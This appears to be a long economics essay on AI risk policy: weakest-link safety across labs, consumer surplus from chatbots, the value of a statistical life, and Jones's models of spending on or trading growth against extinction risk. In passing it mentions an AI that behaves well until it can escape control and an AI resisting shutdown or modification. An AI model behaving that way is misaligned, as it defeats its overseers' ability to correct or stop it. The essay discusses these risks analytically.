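For some public goods, only the total contribution matters. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne slows global warming by the same amount whichever country does it. For others, the smallest contribution decides the outcome. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of a low-lying island where each resident builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. In a storm, the sea comes in over the lowest wall. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, applied this weakest-link idea to the eradication of smallpox, which could have spread again from any one country where it survived.

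Published research on controlling AI systems is mostly a total-effort good, because each lab can use the others' findings. Withholding a system that could help someone make a pandemic virus is closer to a weakest-link good, because the protection fails if even one lab releases such a system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

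Suppose three labs' safety efforts, on a scale of 0 to 10, are 9, 9 and 2. If the public's protection depends on the total effort, it is 20, and any lab can raise it. If it depends on the lowest effort (the "weakest link"), it is 2, and only the third lab can raise it. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one is not careful enough. If each has an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

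When safety depends on the total effort of all labs, each lab is tempted to do less and rely on the others. When it depends on the weakest link, a lab that does less than the rest lowers its own protection too, so labs with enough to lose may all keep their effort high if they trust each other. But no lab gains by doing more than the least careful one, so they can also get stuck at a low level of effort. Research subsidies suit the total-effort case, while a minimum standard suits the weakest-link case, provided that it covers the least careful developer, who may be in a rival country.

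Gan's model adds up the risks from each lab, so one lab's restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule would, whereas it would achieve nothing in a pure weakest-link case.

### When competition makes AI safer

Many AI failures hurt the customer, and firms compete to prevent those. A bank facing a 2% yearly chance that an AI system causes it a $50 million loss would pay up to $1 million a year more for a system without that fault. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety work is hard to separate from improvements in product quality, and predicts that fierce competition will lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) also accepts that responsible development may help firms move faster, though less than other investments would. A firm will then spend on responsible development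 only until another dollar would earn more elsewhere.

Customer pressure for safety varies between markets. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often know less about the product and may not bear the harm it does to others. When a lab uses a model only internally, there are no customers to demand safety, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

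Concern for its reputation can also make a firm more careful, if people can trace the harm to its product and the firm would still be in business afterwards. Another argument for competition is that rival firms that release their systems early find faults that their own testers missed, and can fix them before the systems become more powerful. This works when early failures are small enough to recover from and resemble the larger failures that might follow. An AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control would give no such warning.

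Customers have little reason to pay for protection against a global catastrophe, since each benefits just as much if another pays. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that AI firms neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition can still reduce such risks when the work that reduces them also improves the product. If a bank pays for a model that criminals can't trick into revealing account details, that model may also be harder to trick into helping someone make a pathogen.

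## Measuring the benefits of AI as surplus

Whether to allow a risky AI release depends on its benefits as well as its dangers. The price of AI is a poor measure of those benefits because about three-quarters of Americans who use chatbots have no paid subscription. Economists therefore estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give up the service.

### What users would take to give up AI

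In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American users of AI chatbots in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

Plotting the share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve. In figures that Collis presented for 2024, 56% of users refused $1, 42% refused $20 and 12% refused $400. The area under the curve is the average minimum sum that users would accept. This equals their average consumer surplus, because anyone who gives up a paid service also saves the subscription fee. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a $20 subscription would give it up for $30.

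In March 2026 the average surplus per user was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* An article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for the main AI firms.

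A minority of users who value AI highly accounts for most of the total. In March 2026, half of users would have accepted about $11 or less to give up AI, and if everyone valued AI at $11, the total would be only $16 billion. Another 12% refused $500, and the calculation treats them as if they would have accepted it. If they had all required $1,000, the total would be about $255 billion. The offers were also hypothetical, and people might choose differently for real money.

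Gross domestic product (GDP) misses most of this surplus because it values goods and services at their prices, and many people use AI for free. GDP also excludes unpaid work at home, including digital chores such as job hunting and travel planning. Stanford University (2026) reports that generative AI makes people 76% to 176% more efficient at these chores. GDP can even rise after a disaster, because repairs count as output.

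The survey total excludes AI firms' profits and AI's external effects, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues say include digital addiction, loss of expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Some of the surplus may also come at other people's expense. A job applicant might want $100 to give up AI while rivals keep it, but much less if the rivals gave it up too.

### The share that innovators keep

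The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured only about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations after the Second World War (*Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER, 2004). This share counts only profit above the normal return on investment and risk. He estimated that an innovator keeps 7% of the surplus in the first year, and that this profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and imitators arrive, while everyone else continues to benefit.

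To see how 7% becomes 2.2%, suppose an innovation is worth $1 a year forever and people discount future money at 9% a year. The innovation is then worth about $12.11 today. The innovator's profits start at 7 cents and shrink by a fifth each year. Together they are worth about 26 cents today, or 2.2% of the innovation's value.

The share of the surplus that firms keep varies between industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep much more than weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public. Nordhaus suspected that investors in the internet bubble had overestimated how much the new firms would keep. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI developers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the main firms' worldwide consumer revenue at about $14 billion in 2025. That is less than a tenth of the surplus of American users alone, and profit is smaller than revenue.

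A developer that considers only its profits therefore underweights the benefits to others as well as the harms. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion, which is 2.2% of its total value to everyone. The total value is then $455 billion, of which $445 billion goes to other people. The table compares this benefit with two possible risks of killing all 340 million Americans, valuing each life at $10 million. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

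| | Risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit to others | 445 | 445 |
| Expected loss of life | –340 | –680 |
| Net effect on others | +105 | –235 |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, other people gain on balance, so the government would have a reason to subsidise the release if the developer would otherwise drop it. At 1 in 5,000, they lose on balance, and the government would have a reason to tax or stop the release. The developer would go ahead in both cases. The external benefit and harm cancel out at a risk of about 1 in 7,600, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new AI system that precisely.

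Correcting for the benefits and the risk separately is useful even when they roughly cancel. A flat subsidy of $105 billion would give the developer no reason to make its system safer. If the government instead paid $445 billion for the benefits and charged $340 billion for the risk, the developer would gain $34 billion by cutting the risk by a tenth.

### When AI changes incomes and prices

Economists draw a demand curve assuming that incomes and other prices stay the same. That is reasonable when valuing one person's month without a chatbot, but not when valuing AI that transforms the economy. In the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), US output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Wages in office, sales and professional work are 11.5% lower, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher. Changes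 of that size would shift demand for almost everything.

If AI lowers all prices by the same percentage, there are two natural ways to measure the benefit to a person with an income of $50,000: the most they would pay to have the change, and the least they would accept to go without it.

| Fall in all prices | Most they would pay for it | Least they would take to forgo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $505 |
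| 10% | $5,000 | $5,556 |
| 90% | $45,000 | $450,000 |

After a 90% fall in prices, $5,000 buys what $50,000 used to buy, so a person with an income of $50,000 could pay $45,000 and live as well as before. To live as well at the old prices as they now can at the new ones, they would need an income of $500,000, which is $450,000 more than they have. Measured by the area under the demand curve, the gain is about $115,000. The three measures are nearly equal for a 1% fall, but for a 90% fall the largest is ten times the smallest.

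A dollar of surplus is also worth less to richer people. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Someone who becomes ten times as rich then gets a tenth as much benefit from an extra dollar. If AI made everyone that rich, $1 trillion of surplus would add as much to their wellbeing as $100 billion would today. Adding up surplus over several decades of rapid growth would therefore exaggerate the benefits unless the analyst gave later dollars less weight.

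Large projects also change each other's value. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers two possible disasters, each of which would halve consumption. Under one assumption about how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, society would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent a disaster that was the only threat, and 40% if the other disaster still threatened. It would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than twice 40% because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last.

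Martin and Pindyck note that the same reasoning applies to "bonanzas", such as research that might greatly raise consumption. If an economist asked people what they would pay for AI tutors, AI-designed drugs and household robots, one at a time, their answers might add up to more than their incomes.

### The price of risking death

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ most when the stake is a person's life. *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?* (Linnerooth, 1982) explains why, using a model of a person who has no heirs and gets pleasure both from spending money and from being alive.

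For a simple version, suppose this person has $2 million, values staying alive at $10 million, and gets the same benefit from every dollar. To remove a risk of death, *r*, the person would pay $10 million × *r*, until the money ran out. To accept the risk, they would want more than that, because they can enjoy the payment only if they survive. The smallest acceptable payment is:

$10 million × *r* / (1 − *r*)

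| Risk of death | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10,010 |
| 10% | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 99% | $2 million | $990 million |
| 100% | $2 million | No sum is enough |

The amounts in the middle column can't exceed the person's wealth, while those in the last column have no limit. In practice the two columns diverge sooner, because extra money brings less and less benefit. If no fortune could make the person's life more than twice as good, no payment could make up for a risk of death above 50%. Linnerooth thought there was probably some risk short of certain death that no payment could make up for.

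In her model, a person who dies loses a finite amount of wellbeing, so she did not conclude that life has infinite value. The price becomes infinite only because money is useless to someone who is sure to die. She therefore accepted money as a measure for small risks of death but not for large ones.

The philosopher John Broome objects to using compensation to measure value even when the risks are small. Most projects slightly raise the risk of death for many people rather than condemning a known person, and each of those people would accept a modest payment in return. Economists add up the payments and count the sum as the cost of the project. Broome's *Trying to value a life* calls this "illegitimate", because the people who die lose just as much as they would have if their names had been known beforehand, in which case the cost would have been infinite. His lecture *How to value a person's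 life* points out that some projects are worthwhile even though they cause deaths, and concludes that compensation is a poor measure of value. Extinction would kill everyone, so people are uncertain only about whether it will happen, and their price for accepting the risk is finite only while they think they will probably survive.

The choice between measuring willingness to pay and willingness to accept depends on who holds the right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much money people would accept to give up AI because the respondents already had access to it. If people also have a right not to be put at risk, then to be consistent, economists should ask how much money people would accept to give up their safety.

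At a risk of 0.1%, the person in the table would pay almost as much to avoid the risk as they would demand to accept it. At a risk of 50%, the outcome depends on who holds the right. Suppose a project would earn its developer $5 million for each person it exposes to that risk. If the developer has the right to proceed, those people can offer at most $2 million each to stop the project, so it goes ahead. If they have the right to refuse, they want at least $10 million each, which the developer cannot afford. The size of the surplus therefore depends on who holds the right, so surplus cannot be used to decide who should hold it. Because some people would refuse any payment, as in the pill experiments, a government that recognised a public right to safety would probably have to set a maximum risk on everyone's behalf.

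### All of AI or only the next system

Comparing AI's annual surplus with the expected cost of a catastrophe would help someone choose between having all of AI and having none. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all Americans, the expected loss would be $3.4 billion a year, far below the surplus of $183 billion. At a 0.1% chance, it would be $3.4 trillion a year, far above the surplus. But developers and regulators usually have to decide about the next system, and if they hold it back, people can still use the existing ones.

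The next table uses invented figures for a more capable and more dangerous system. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Surplus | Annual risk | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 183 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 179.6 |
| Existing tools and the new system | 220 | 1 in 50,000 | 68 | 152 |
| Change due to the new system | +37 | | +64.6 | –27.6 |

Like the charcoal town's last two sacks, the new system does more harm than good. It makes Americans $27.6 billion a year worse off, although AI as a whole still does more good than harm.

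Survey respondents valued the loss of every AI tool at once, so the surveys do not measure what a new system would add. Some results hint that many users would gain little from one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that people can easily switch between them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the average user's valuation fell slightly between March and July 2026, a period of rapid technical progress, and that the total rose because the number of users grew. The fall in the average is weak evidence, because newer users may value AI less than early users did.

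The next system might also be worth far more than consumer surveys suggest, especially if its main use is in research. If the system in the table also led to treatments that prevented 5,000 American deaths a year, and each life is valued at $10 million, its benefits would rise by $50 billion. The loss of $27.6 billion would become a gain of $22.4 billion.

The comparison also has to use the risk that the new system adds, rather than an estimate for AI as a whole such as Amodei's. The benefits and risks a release adds also depend on rivals. If another firm would launch an equally useful system three months later, the earlier release gives the public only three months of extra benefits. If the other firm would also have spent those months making its system safer, the earlier release also exposes the public to more risk.

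## What it is worth to avoid a risk of extinction

The calculations so far have valued each American life at $10 million, a figure economists derive from the small risks that people take at work and at home. Jones has used it to work out what share of GDP the United States should spend to make extinction by AI less likely, and his answers range from zero to more than a quarter.

### The value of a statistical life

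Suppose two construction jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Each year, ten thousand workers in the dangerous job together earn an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists say these workers value a statistical life at $10 million, which is the extra pay divided by the extra risk. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be. Purchases of safety equipment give similar evidence. If a household pays $50 for a smoke alarm, and one alarm in 200,000 prevents a death, the household values a statistical life at $10 million or more.

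Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on wage studies to value a life, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce risk. For 2021, the Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million, the Environmental Protection Agency at about $12.2 million and the Department of Health and Human Services at about $12.1 million. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, and has since risen with prices and real incomes to $14.2 million for 2025. The $10 million figure is therefore lower than current official values.

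Wage studies are open to dispute. Dangerous jobs often require few qualifications and pay badly, so researchers have to separate the effect of danger from everything else that determines a wage. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, rejects the premise that workers receive extra pay for danger. If workers don't know the risks, or have no safer job to go to, their wages are weak evidence of what safety is worth to them.

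A single figure per life also ignores age. Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) reports a study in which the economist Kip Viscusi values an extra year of life at $600,000 to $800,000. For someone with 40 years left, that comes to between $14 million and $18 million if future years are discounted at 3% annually. Extinction would kill children as well as pensioners, so a measure based on years gives it a higher average cost per death than a disease like Covid-19, which mostly kills the old.

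### How much to spend

Jones starts from the pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, he suggests, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison is loose, since 1.3 million Americans died despite the sacrifice, and Jones sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model by Jones and two colleagues, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44%, Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects every other country too. The pandemic sacrifice may therefore not predict how much Americans would give up to prevent extinction.

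Using the value of a statistical life gives larger estimates. At $10 million a life, each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. The payment would protect the rest of a person's life, so it makes sense to spread it out. Over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of US GDP per person ($85,000).

Whether to spend that much depends on how much risk the money would remove. The representative person in Jones's model has income *y*, spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

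u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × βV

The first term, u(*c*), is the benefit from consumption today. V is the benefit from the rest of the person's life once the danger has passed, and β reduces it slightly because it comes later. The person receives V only if they survive. The chance of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as safety spending rises.

The best choice is to keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would have done through consumption. With a life worth $10 million, the last dollar from each person must cut the risk by one in 10 million. Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, *s*, that should go to safety:

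*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that this is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of consumption for the average American, who consumes $56,000 a year. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he treats as a rough lower bound on the share of GDP to spend.

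For a fuller answer, he has to assume how the risk falls as spending grows. In his baseline, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. On these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this result.

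| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
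| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Greater effectiveness can reduce the recommended spending, as in the sixth row, because less money then does the job.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

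### What the money would buy

In September 2026, Wolfers presented the argument to a wider audience in *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* In a later summary, *Behind Every Number is a Person* (2026), he wrote that Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion. Wolfers thinks the same logic may justify spending 1% of GDP, more than $300 billion a year, on AI safety.

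Airbags are a bargain because each life costs only $1.2 million to save, and researchers can check that figure against records of real crashes. Nobody has such a record for preventing extinction. Jones's figures for effectiveness are assumptions, and modest changes to them can reduce the answer to zero. Suppose money could remove only a tenth of the 1% risk instead of half. By the time the danger arrives, the average person will be ten years older, and the rest of their life will be worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth 120 × 0.1%, or 12% of a year's GDP. In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile only if this product is greater than 1:

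share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates × years of spending × value of eliminating it all

Here it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.12 = 0.6, so the best amount to spend is zero. In the baseline it is 3.

Yet even the baseline recommendation is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000. The model appears to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If all ten years of cost are included and the other assumptions stay the same, the baseline recommendation falls from 15.8% to zero, and the recommendation with one future generation falls from 29.5% to about 5%. The average from the simulations would also fall, because they use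 the same formula. The lower bound of 1.8% makes sense as a single payment of $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for the country, rather than an annual one.

A larger risk would again justify heavy spending. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 5%, optimal spending in the model is about 8% of GDP a year, even when the cost of all ten years is included.

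A simpler calculation does not use the model. Dividing the cost per American by $10 million gives the fall in risk that would make the spending worthwhile.

| Spending each year for ten years | Total cost per American | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $290 | 3 in 100,000 |
| $100 billion | $2,900 | 3 in 10,000 |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $9,100 | 9 in 10,000 |

In a talk in August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion "straightforward to justify". To be worth the money, it would have to cut a 1% risk to 0.97%. On his baseline curve, even 1% of GDP a year would reduce the risk only slightly more than that, and it would need to reduce it about three times as much to be worthwhile. But the curve doesn't allow for the possibility that the first few billion dollars do far more good than the rest. Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year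 is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. With so little spent, some cheap and useful research has probably gone unfunded. This supports a large increase from today's level better than it supports any particular share of GDP.

### From small risks to large ones

The $10 million figure was estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it by a 50% risk of death gives $5 million, which is more than most people own or will ever earn. An average American with 40 years left to live will consume $2.24 million, at $56,000 a year.

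The next table shows what such a person would pay if the money came evenly out of all 40 years. It uses Jones's assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value: a risk aversion coefficient, gamma, of 2, which means that a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. If *r* is the risk and *k* is the value of life divided by remaining consumption (here about 4.5), the person would give up this share of their consumption to remove the risk:

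*kr* / (1 + *kr*)

| Risk removed | $10 million × risk | Most the person would pay | Share of remaining consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,960 | 0.4% |
| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 | 4% |
| 10% | $1 million | $690,000 | 31% |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.5 million | 69% |

Simple multiplication gives an accurate enough estimate of what people would pay to remove a 1% risk, the level in Jones's baseline, but overstates it by almost half at 10%, the low end of Amodei's estimate for AI as a whole. A 50% risk is 50 times as large as a 1% risk, but people would pay only about 16 times as much to remove it, because they would already be giving up food and housing. The amount people would pay therefore understates how much worse a large risk is than a small one.

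### One disaster or many separate deaths

Suppose a world of eight billion people could face either of two threats. The first has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. The second is certain to kill 800 million people, chosen at random. Under either threat, the expected number of deaths is 800 million and each person has a 10% chance of dying. If economists add up what individuals would pay for their own safety, the two threats have the same cost.

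Chevalier points out that Jones's model depends on this kind of addition, because it values the loss of all human life as the sum of individual lives. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* also questions whether extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

The main reason to treat extinction as worse than other disasters is that nobody would remain to recover from it. The Australian Treasury lecture contrasts it with wars and recessions, after which people rebuild. In a survey described by Shulman and Thornley, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. That share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

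Someone who gives no weight to future people could reasonably fear the certain deaths of 800 million people more than a 10% risk of extinction. The survivors would grieve, and their economies might collapse. The loss of life would also fall on only some people. With the extinction risk, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies.

Concern for one's family can make a shared risk seem either better or worse than separate risks. If each member of a family of four faces a separate 10% risk of death, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them dies, but only a 1-in-10,000 chance that all four do. If they share a single 10% risk, there is a 10% chance that all four die and no chance that some die and leave the others bereaved. A mother would prefer the shared risk if her greatest fear is outliving her children, but separate risks if she most wants at least one of them to survive. Wage studies cannot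 show which kind of risk people prefer, because they measure only separate risks.

Spending on asteroid defence is some evidence of what governments will pay to avoid a disaster on this scale. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion learning to deflect asteroids and roughly halved the risk that one would destroy the country. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at around $750,000 each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, which allows for people being ten years older when the disaster happens.

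One explanation she considers is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. She also suggests that the public cannot judge such small probabilities and that other countries are leaving the Americans and Europeans to pay. But a buyer may have been willing to pay more than the price, like the household that would have paid $12 for charcoal priced at $6.50. The low figure shows that the government undervalued lives only if it could have bought more protection at a similar price and declined.

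### Leaving out future generations

If we count the trillions of people who might one day live, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would never accept such sacrifices, and that governments do not need the argument because the interests of the living already justify much more spending.

Before Shulman and Thornley, the judge Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction. Shulman and Thornley regard Posner's book as a precedent for their own approach. They cite Matheny's paper as an example of a method they reject, which is to count future generations when estimating a measure's cost per life saved and then compare that cost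 with the spending limits governments use for ordinary policies. A government that did this consistently would spend far more than most of its citizens wanted.

Their own calculation concerns disasters that kill at least five billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a disaster from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war over the next decade at about 1.85%. They propose a ten-year package of precautions costing less than $400 billion and assume that it would cut this chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who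 are already alive.

The package would still break even if it cut the risk by only 0.06 points. The margin is thinner under other measures of the value of life. If a year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, roughly an old rule of thumb for medical spending updated for inflation and growth, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. Viscusi's figures are at least six times as high.

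As in Jones's model, the weakest estimate is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that differ only in ways we are unsure about, and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think this is a low bar. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would cut a 1% risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of the reduction they assume. Part of the difference arises because most of the package goes on pandemic precautions, such as vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which are better understood than methods of controlling advanced AI.

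AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the package. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000.

Shulman and Thornley expect a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future people full weight, because the most effective measures protect both present and future people. Refuges are an exception, because a well-stocked bunker would save few of the people now alive, but its occupants could rebuild civilisation. Governments could still fund refuges if enough citizens cared about the distant future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would support spending $1.65 billion a year.

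### When safety means slower AI

All of these figures rest on the assumption that a government can buy safety. The economist Joshua Gans objects that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI's progress dramatically. Lashkari similarly observes that most proposed precautions would affect AI development as well as safety. They would then also delay AI's benefits, a loss that does not appear in any safety budget. Wolfers's producer raised this difficulty using Wolfers's own car analogy, asking whether AI can be made safer without performing worse, as airbags make a car safer without affecting how it drives. Jones's earlier work directly addresses the choice between faster growth and lower extinction risk.

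Gans also doubts that a superintelligent AI would kill people to stop them from destroying it. People refuse to slow AI down because it is so valuable to them, and he argues that, for the same reason, they would not threaten to destroy it. The AI would therefore have no need to kill them unless it stopped being useful.

Gans's argument works better for AI in general than for any one system. Developers replace and retrain valuable systems whenever they can build better ones, and Shulman and Thornley note that a powerful AI might learn that letting people switch it off or modify it is a poor way to achieve its goals. An AI could also harm people while competing with them for resources, even if they posed no threat to it. If Gans's argument led someone to lower their estimate of the risk from 1% to 0.5%, avoiding it would still be worth $50,000 per person. The argument also does not apply to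 people who use AI to do harm, a danger that Gans expects to come sooner and thinks deserves more attention.

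## Trading faster growth against a risk of extinction

If making AI safer means slowing it down, people give up some economic growth for safety. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how large a risk of extinction faster growth could justify. His answers range from zero to more than 90%, depending mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, whether AI also lengthens lives, and how much weight he gives the future.

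### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year while it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years, *T*, to run it before switching it off for good. If *g* is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk, then:

consumption = today's consumption × e<sup>gT</sup>

chance of survival = e<sup>–δT</sup>

Ten years of AI would raise consumption to 2.7 times today's level and leave a 90% chance that humanity survives. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so the choice of *T* is a single bet, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

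One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* but adds a chance δ of losing everything. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, the gain is *g* and the expected loss is δ × *v*. Society should keep the AI running until the two are equal, which happens when:

*v* = *g*/δ

Here *g*/δ is 10, so society should switch off the AI when *v* reaches 10. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 ($10 million spread over 40 years) and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6 today. *v* rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much.

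### How much better money can make life

How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on the risk aversion coefficient, gamma (γ). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. Jones uses a standard formula for the benefit of a year of life with consumption *c*:

u(*c*) = ū + *c*<sup>1–γ</sup>/(1 – γ), or ū + log *c* if γ = 1

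The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. Jones chooses it so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. The table shows the formula's results for this ū, in units of one year's consumption today.

| Consumption | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
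| 55 times today's | 10 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

If gamma is above 1, utility is bounded, meaning that the benefit can never exceed ū. With a gamma of 2, infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. With a gamma of 1, known as log utility, the benefit has no upper limit.

At a 1% annual risk, this difference has a dramatic effect on how long society should run the AI.

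| Gamma | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, *g*/δ is only 5. Since *v* is already 6, society should never switch the AI on, whatever gamma is.

That last result is sensitive to the inputs used to calculate *v*. In his later work on safety spending, Jones put consumption at $56,000, which lowers *v* to about 4.5. With log utility, society's best choice is then to run the more dangerous AI for five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction. Raising the value of a life to the US transportation department's latest figure, $14.2 million, brings *v* back above 6, and it is again best to leave the AI off.

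Rich and poor people would also disagree about how long to run AI. With a gamma of 2 and a 1% annual risk of extinction, someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times her own annual consumption, so she would want no AI. Someone who consumes half the average would want it to run for 11 years, at a total extinction risk of 11%.

Jones also assumes that growth stops when the AI does. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) instead assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, so people gain less from running the AI despite the risk. In the case where this change matters most, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

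### A single chance to say yes or no

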